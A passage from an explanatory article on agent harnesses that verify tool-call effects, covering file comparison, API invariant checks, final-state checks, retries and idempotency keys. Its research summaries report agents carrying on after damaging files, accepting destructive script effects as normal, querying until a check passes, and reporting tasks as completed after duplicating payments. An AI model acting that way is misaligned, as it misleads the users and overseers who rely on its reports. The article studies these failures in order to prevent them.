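RECEIPT prevents a different accident in Terminus 2, which types the agent's keystrokes into its open terminal. In one task, the agent had queued the command `cd ..` to run after a database migration. The migration script prompted for input, read `cd ..` as the answer, and rebuilt the database. When RECEIPT was on, it held back the queued keystrokes and reported the prompt, and the agent answered "n". The agent completed all 25 traps with RECEIPT and 17 without it, but the test covered only one model, which attempted each trap once.

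### Comparing files before and after

RECEIPT can show that a command is waiting, but not what a finished command changed. A harness can detect those changes by comparing the files before and after each command runs, without having to interpret the command.

In the accident where an agent moves three files into a missing folder, `project`, the first move renames `one.txt` to `project`. Suppose the harness lists the files before and after the second move, `mv two.txt project`.

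| Name | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `project` | File, 310 bytes | File, 95 bytes |
| `two.txt` | File, 95 bytes | Missing |
| `three.txt` | File, 120 bytes | File, 120 bytes |

The command itself prints nothing, but the harness could return:

`Exit status: 0. No longer present: two.txt. Content replaced: project (file, 310 → 95 bytes).`

This would warn the agent before it moved `three.txt`. File sizes alone would miss an edit that leaves the length unchanged, so a harness should compare checksums as well.

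If the project uses Git, a version-control system, `git status` gives a similar list with little effort. However, it compares the files with the last commit, not with their state just before the command. A file the agent had already edited is therefore listed as modified both before and after the command, even if the command emptied it. `git status` also leaves out files outside the project's repository and files Git is configured to ignore. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that the ignored files are often the sensitive ones.

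Public reports of agents misusing files often describe damage outside the project. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 such reports, of which 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Among those 207, 42% of the cases with a known location involved files outside the project. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. People mostly report dramatic failures, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

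The same researchers built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between an agent and the real files. It holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user approves them. After each command, YoloFS gives the agent a list of the files the command created, modified or deleted. The agent can also restore the filesystem to an earlier state.

The test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its instructions didn't mention looking for damage. Without YoloFS, it avoided the damage in only one task, where it inspected the program first and asked the user. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. For example, after running a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes, it saw that two files were gone, decided this was odd for a linter, and restored them.

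In the other three tasks, the agent received an accurate list and accepted the damage. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The agent took this to be a normal part of deployment. An installation script overwrote two settings files, and the agent called the new contents "safe and expected for a dependency installation". Because YoloFS hadn't yet applied the changes, the user could still have rejected them.

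The projects in this test contained at most 41 lines of code, so the lists were short. Installing a software package can create thousands of files, and a harness would have to summarize them without hiding the one that matters.

### Checking a web service's answers

For a calendar or database on somebody else's server, where comparing local files doesn't help, a harness can send the service additional requests and see whether the answers agree. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes a system called SilentGuard that does this.

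Suppose an agent asks a catalog how many samples passed quality control and came from tumors. The harness requests two more counts, one for samples that passed and did not come from tumors, and one for all samples that passed. For any two conditions A and B, a working service must satisfy:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

If 120 samples passed and 45 of them came from tumors, the tumor and non-tumor counts should be 45 and 75, which add up to 120. If the service ignores the tumor condition, it returns 120 for both, and they add up to 240. The agent's original request returned a plausible number with a 200 status, so only the additional requests expose the fault.

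If a result fails the check, SilentGuard resends the request in case the fault was temporary. If the second result also fails, the harness removes the number and tells the agent to try another query or answer that the count "cannot be determined". It rejects any final answer with an unchecked count, and after two rejections it gives the "cannot be determined" answer itself. Some of its other checks rely on patterns in earlier replies and may be wrong, so a result that fails one of those stays visible with a warning.

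The researchers tested seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on counting tasks with six kinds of fault.

| What the harness does after a failed check | Wrong answers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| Warns, and the prompt permits "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| Withholds the count | 1.7% | 0–4% |

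The warning failed even though agents noticed it. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on tasks without a fault to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. But each task told the agent to return a number in the form `count=<n>`, and most agents did. Allowing agents to give a different answer made the warning far more useful, much as the `FAILED` status did in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues. This permission barely helped without a check, because agents then had no sign of a fault, and 73.3% of their answers were wrong.

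Withholding the failed count leaves less to the model's judgment. The researchers also tried showing it but accepting only checked counts as answers. In that setup, 8.8% of answers were wrong. About half of these came from agents that kept trying other queries until one passed the check and then reported its count.

Newer models responded differently to a warning. The warning cut GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, and adding permission to abstain cut them to 2.3%. With both the warning and permission to abstain, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna still gave wrong answers in 35.9% and 45.1% of runs. When SilentGuard withheld the count, none of the three models gave wrong answers in more than 1.4% of runs.

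With SilentGuard, agents avoid wrong answers mostly by not answering. In the main test, 95.8% of runs with a fault ended without a count, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. This is a reasonable trade if faults are fairly rare. Dip and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of runs had a fault, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Without it, they would answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong.

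The researchers also let the harness repair the count by calculating it another way. This worked well on the faults they had designed it for. On six new kinds of fault, however, the harness marked 49 incorrect repaired counts as verified, creating the kind of false belief it is supposed to prevent.

A simpler check, comparing each request with the service's published list of parameters, was enough for most of the faults the researchers found in real services. Ten of 15 public research services ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered total. One of them, the chemistry database ChEMBL, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. When agents worked from documentation with one wrong filter name, 89.8% of their answers were wrong, compared with 21.3% with SilentGuard and 21.0% with the parameter check alone.

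All these tests used read operations. For a write, the harness could read the record back and compare it with the request, which Dip and colleagues suggest but didn't test. SilentGuard resends failed requests, but the harness would have to avoid this for writes because it could repeat a payment.

### A final check that ignores the agent's account

A harness can also wait until the agent declares the task finished and then inspect the result. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for office and desktop tasks that does this with a separate model. The checking model receives the user's original request and can read files and application data, but it can't edit files. It never sees the working agent's messages or plan, so a confident but false summary can't influence it. If it finds a fault, the agent goes back to work, for up to three rounds.

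In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A file in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar's own storage contained only 8. The checking model inspected the calendar's storage and rejected the result, which would have passed if the model had checked only the downloaded file.

With Claude Opus 4.8, StateAct fully completed 29 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, when it used the final check, and 25 when it didn't. The average score, which includes partial credit, was 61.6% with the check and 57.5% without it. The four-task difference could be partly due to chance.

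The final check is good at finding missing or misplaced results but poor at finding wrong values. It passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results it examined. When the working agent had misread an instruction or a source document, the checking model often misread it the same way and reached the same wrong answer.

As a result, a pass gave almost no information about whether the whole task was correct. Of the 105 results that reached the check, 28% were fully correct, compared with 29% of the 96 that passed. A rejection was much stronger evidence, since eight of the nine results the check finally rejected were faulty. These figures leave out some of the check's benefit because they describe the results after any corrections. The check sent the agent back to work in 28 tasks, six of which ended in full success.

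### What each method can miss

| Method | Remote effects | Delayed effects | Changes by others | A wrong but valid change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the process (RECEIPT) | Can't see them | Misses what happens after the command ends | Can't see them | Doesn't check |
| Testing a service's answers (SilentGuard) | Sees only what the service will return | May run before the service has updated its data | May mistake them for a fault, or miss a fault because of them | Checks the agent's request, not what the user wanted |
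| Comparing files | Misses an upload that leaves local files unchanged | Misses changes made after the second listing | A simple listing attributes them to the command | Shows the change, but the agent has to judge it |
| Final check (StateAct) | Sees only services it can read | Sees only what has happened by then | Usually can't tell who made a change | Often passes it |

A harness should therefore include the limits of its check in the report. Suppose an agent uses a shell command to add an event to an online calendar. A report of "No changes" would be accurate for the local files, but the agent could take it to mean that the request had failed, and send it again. A better report would be:

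`Files compared: /work only. Changes: none. Remote services: not checked.`

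## What should an agent do when the reply leaves the outcome open?

A reply can be true and still not show whether the action succeeded. A payment service may return "pending", a booking system may return "submitted", and a slow request may end in a timeout. An error can also arrive after the change has gone through, as happened to the agent that paid a coworker twice on Venmo.

### One reply, two outcomes

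Suppose a customer returns a $60 lamp and an agent calls a refund tool. The tool returns `{"status": "submitted", "message": "Result not yet confirmed"}`. The agent would get this same reply whether the refund went through or the service dropped it.

| What the agent does next | If the refund went through | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the refund again | The customer receives $120 | The customer receives $60 |
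| Treats the refund as done | The customer receives $60 | The customer receives nothing |
| Looks up the order's refunds and resends only if there is none | The customer receives $60 | The customer receives $60 |

If nine in ten such requests go through, an agent that always resends will pay nine customers in ten twice, and one that always stops will leave one in ten unpaid. The agent can avoid both errors only by looking up whether each payment went through.

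*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make that lookup. It gave 15 open-weight models twelve tasks that required a change, such as booking a train, refunding an order or posting invoices. The agent's first call to the tool for the main action returned "submitted", "pending" or "processing", with a message that the result wasn't confirmed. Each model attempted each task twice. The action had taken effect in only one of the two runs, but everything the agent had seen up to that point was the same in both. Every task also included a legitimate way to check whether the action had taken effect, such as a list of the refunds on an order.

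| Reply to the main action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 70 of 180 |
| Unconfirmed, and the action had taken effect | 67 of 180 |
| Unconfirmed, and the action had not taken effect | 14 of 180 |

When the reply left the outcome open, the models did about as well as usual if the action had happened and almost always failed if it hadn't. Agents received such a reply in 310 runs. In 235 of these, they neither looked up the affected record nor successfully repeated the action. They looked up the record first in 63 runs and repeated the action first in 12, so stopping too early was a much more common mistake than retrying blindly. The two strongest models, versions of Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4, each completed 11 of the 12 tasks with ordinary replies. With replies that left the outcome open, they completed 11 and 12 of 24.

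The models were fairly small, and each attempted each version of a task only once. Stronger models do much better, at least after a timeout. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on LIMBO, a set of six simulated services. When a write had taken effect but returned a timeout, six frontier models duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before resending. When it returned a server error instead, they duplicated it in 8% of runs. For two weaker models, the rates were 18% and 47%.

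The wording of the reply may explain part of the gap between the two studies, since a timeout is an error and "submitted" isn't. Li's instructions also asked for every action to happen exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% of the runs in which a lookup could have revealed the outcome, mostly because of the weaker models.

### Checking before retrying

A harness can make the lookup compulsory. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes a wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and its tools, that handles each write as follows:

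1. It sends the action and passes on any clear success or failure.
2. If the reply is unclear, it waits briefly and runs a read-only check of the action's postcondition.
3. If the check returns true, the wrapper reports success.
4. If it returns false, the wrapper sends the action again.
5. If it returns unknown, the wrapper waits and checks again, up to a limit.

The researchers tested this with Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. They made the tools time out, show updates late or complete only part of an action. Each cell in the table gives the share of 25 runs with a duplicated action.

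| Fault level | Customer task, retry without checking | Customer task, wrapper | Invoice task, retry without checking | Invoice task, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

At the high fault level, the wrapper also raised task success on the customer task from 64% to 100%. The comparison is biased in the wrapper's favor, though, because the other agents had instructions to retry without checking. A sensible agent would probably have scored higher than 64%.

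Most of the benefit came from the check. In a separate test on the customer task, agents that retried without checking succeeded in about 58% of runs. Agents with the full wrapper succeeded in 72%, and those with a version that checked but never retried succeeded in 80%. The difference between the last two may be due to chance, but a retry does risk a new fault or a duplicate.

A poor check introduces new errors. If it tests only whether an invoice row exists, it returns true for a row with the wrong amount, and the wrapper reports a half-finished write as a success. The researchers' check also compares the invoice number and the amount to prevent this. A refund check needs similar care because the order may already have a refund for another item. If a check is too strict, it returns false for a write that worked, and the wrapper duplicates the write.

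In the published algorithm, the wrapper returns "failure" if the check keeps returning "unknown" until the limit, even though the action may have worked. The agent could then tell the customer that the refund failed, or try the refund again. Returning "unknown" to the agent would be better.

### When the check comes too early

Suppose the wrapper checks for the refund after ten seconds, but the order page takes two minutes to show new refunds. Without "unknown" as a possible result, the check would return false, the agent would issue the refund again, and the customer would receive $120. In LIMBO, agents that checked before resending a write that had already taken effect still duplicated it in 13.4% of runs when the read tool lagged, compared with 0.8% when it was up to date.

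Sometimes the outcome doesn't exist yet. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) describes a card payment that a shop submits at second 10 and that settles at second 300. An agent takes over the order at second 120. Even a query to the authoritative record returns "unknown", because the payment has neither succeeded nor failed. If the agent submits a new payment, the customer pays twice. If it waits and queries the record again, it can still ship the goods before the deadline at second 600.

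A request that is still on its way is the hardest case. In LIMBO, some writes timed out and then took effect 90 seconds later. The frontier models duplicated these writes in 56% of runs because they checked for the write, found nothing, and sent it again before the original took effect.

Li proves that checking cannot fully solve this. Until a late request takes effect and becomes visible, every lookup returns the same result as if the service had lost the request. An agent that always finishes the task after a lost request must resend within some time T of the timeout, so it will also resend a late one. If λ is the lag before a read shows a new write, any request that takes effect more than T + λ after the timeout produces a duplicate.

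Waiting works only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. If a request can take effect at most two minutes after the timeout, and the read tool lags by up to three minutes, a lookup five minutes after the timeout will show whether the request took effect. With the fixed 90-second delay, a harness that assumed a limit of 120 seconds got 99% of runs exactly right. When Li varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours, a harness that assumed a limit of one hour got only 84% right, and the average task took 50 minutes. Among agents that chose their own waiting time, all 123 that waited at least a minute before resending a late request created a duplicate, mostly because they allowed for the read tool's lag but not for the request's own delay.

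A read tool that doesn't show late writes may do harm. The frontier models duplicated 28% to 31% of non-repeatable writes when they could look them up, but only 13% when they had no read tool. Without one, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened. A harness can also discourage models from asking. When GPT-6 Sol was told that its harness would verify before any retry, it asked the operator less often, and its duplicate rate after late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

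### Idempotency keys

A more reliable solution is to make the retry harmless. It already is for an idempotent action such as "set the order's status to refunded", but retrying "pay the customer $60" could pay the customer twice.

A service can make a payment safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to one intended action. The service stores the key with the result, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored result instead of paying again. This also works if the original request is delayed and arrives after the retry, because the second copy to arrive has no effect.

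*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) explains why this matters after a lookup returns "not found". The table shows how many refunds the customer ends up with.

| Next action | The request failed for good | It is still in progress | It worked but isn't visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resend with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When Li added keys to every non-repeatable write in LIMBO, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for requests that the network delivered twice. A lookup can't prevent duplicates caused by double delivery, because the agent receives an ordinary success reply and has no reason to look.

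Agents attached a key in 98% of runs without being told to. The remaining duplicates came from mistakes with the keys. In 432 cases, an agent resent a late request with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. When the original request had no key, 68% of resends produced a duplicate. Both resends with a new key that the agent had made up, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, also produced duplicates.

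Models can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key along with an invalid one. Luna used the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose correctly. It is safer for the harness itself to create the key, store it, and attach it to every retry.

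The harness then has to identify which calls belong to the same intended action. The wrapper in "Verified Tool Calls" calculates its key from the agent, the action, the arguments and the approximate time. If a user wants two identical payments close together, both could get the same key, and the service would skip the second.

Keys also expire. In RetryBench, the service stores them for 24 hours, and after that a resend could pay again. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that even before a key expires, the stored result shows only that the action happened once, not that its effect still stands. For example, somebody may have reversed the refund since.

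### When an old attempt undoes newer work

Retrying an idempotent request can still be unsafe if other changes follow, because the original request may arrive late and overwrite them. Setting a customer's address, for example, is idempotent. Suppose an agent sets the address to Oak Street, gets a timeout, and retries successfully. The customer then moves, and the agent changes the address to Elm Street. If the original request arrives now, the address goes back to Oak Street, even though the agent received a success reply for Elm Street.

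*Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026), by the researcher who built LIMBO, states the stronger condition that a retry needs. Let A be the repeated action and B a later one, carried out from left to right:

- Idempotence: A; A = A
- Safety after a later action: A; B; A = A; B

The two address changes meet the idempotence condition but not the other. If B changed the phone number instead, a late copy of A would do no harm.

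A delayed call can damage the file that its retry has just saved. The MCP project's filesystem server marks its `write_file` tool as idempotent, but the tool replaces an existing file by emptying it and then writing the new text. Li paused an original call and let a retry overtake it.

| Event | Content of the file |
|---|---|
| The original call opens the file and stalls | Old text |
| The retry runs and reports success | New text |
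| The original call resumes and empties the file | Nothing |
| The original call writes its text | New text |

An agent that read the file at the third step would find it empty, despite the success reply. A test that checked only the final state would miss the problem. The empty file appeared in all three runs where the retry went ahead, and in none of the three where the harness waited for the original call to finish.

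Waiting doesn't help if the original reply is lost. Li compared three rules on nine such cases. Always retrying finished all nine workflows but got three wrong. Always waiting for the lost reply finished none. Retrying only when the condition above held finished six correctly and left three open. Li chose these cases to expose the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs.

The developer of a service can prevent the address error with idempotency keys, which let the service recognize the late request as a copy of a completed one. The developer can also prevent it with a version check, where the client sends the version of the record it last saw and the service rejects the write if the record has changed.

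### Do effect labels help?

A model can use a tool's description to determine whether a call is safe to repeat. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) label every tool with one of four effects.

| Effect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Calculates from its arguments alone | Work out the date of next Friday |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | List emails |
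| Write | Makes a change that the agent can correct later | Move a calendar event |
| Destructive | Makes a change that can't be taken back | Send an email or issue a refund |

A separate label records whether the tool is idempotent. Cancelling an order, for instance, is destructive but idempotent.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on office tasks and then tested it on 547 tasks in an online shop it had never seen. The trained model made 24 destructive calls without asking the user first, while the untrained model made only 7. Training had taught the model to ask before using particular office tools, and much of that habit didn't carry over to the shop. Another version, trained with the labels in the tool descriptions, made 19 such calls, but the difference from 24 could be due to chance. That version had also seen some tools under different names, so the labels may not have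 caused even this small drop.

This test measured whether the model asked for permission, not whether it retried safely. LIMBO provides more direct evidence about retries. Adding a "not idempotent" warning to every write tool didn't help: duplicates occurred in 24% of runs, compared with 22% without the warning. Removing information about how long reads lag behind writes raised duplicates from 22% to 34%. Models seem to make better use of information about when to check than of a general warning.

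General advice after an error can make an agent less likely to complete its task. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared a message containing a list of unfinished steps and recovery advice with a neutral message inviting the agent to take another turn. GPT-4o mini completed 57.4% of tasks with the advice and 65.7% with the neutral message. In the 20 runs that accounted for the advice's losses, the agent gave up after a temporary rate limit, possibly because it was instructed to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked.

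### What the tool should return

A tool that can't yet report the outcome should return an identifier for the operation, a status that is explicitly unsettled, and the call that will settle it. For the refund, the reply could be:

```json
{
  "operation_id": "rf_291",
  "status": "unsettled",
  "check_with": "get_refund(operation_id='rf_291')",
  "check_after_seconds": 30,
  "retry": "Only with the same idempotency key, before 15:00 UTC on 6 December"
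}
```

The identifier lets the agent look up this refund rather than any refund on the order. "Unsettled" is harder to mistake for success than "submitted." The agent needs the last field because it can't determine from the status alone whether it may repeat the call.

Existing tools seldom indicate whether a call is safe to repeat after a failure. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, caused 21 failures on ten MCP servers. The machine-readable fields indicated an error in 18 cases, but never whether the client could safely retry. The sample is small, and some servers gave more detail in ordinary text.

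The task handles in MCP's extension for slow actions give the agent part of what it needs. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the client polls for the result with `tasks/get`, and the status can be `working`, `input_required`, `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled`. None of these is meant for cases where the server itself can't determine the outcome, for example because its request to a bank timed out. The `completed` status, like `resultType: complete`, doesn't rule out an error, as the Agentic AI Foundation notes.

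The call that settles the outcome must distinguish "not found" from "failed". In RetryBench, the authoritative lookup reports that an operation didn't run only once the operation has ended and can't take effect later. Because of that guarantee, an agent that gets this report can safely send the refund again. After a "not found" reply, the agent should keep treating the outcome as unknown. If it is still unknown after the service's stated maximum delay, the agent should hand the case to a person and tell the customer that the refund is unconfirmed. In LIMBO, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

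A call that times out returns no identifier, so the harness should create one before the call, send it with the request, and use it as the idempotency key if the service accepts one. After a timeout, the harness can give the agent the same kind of reply that the tool would have returned.
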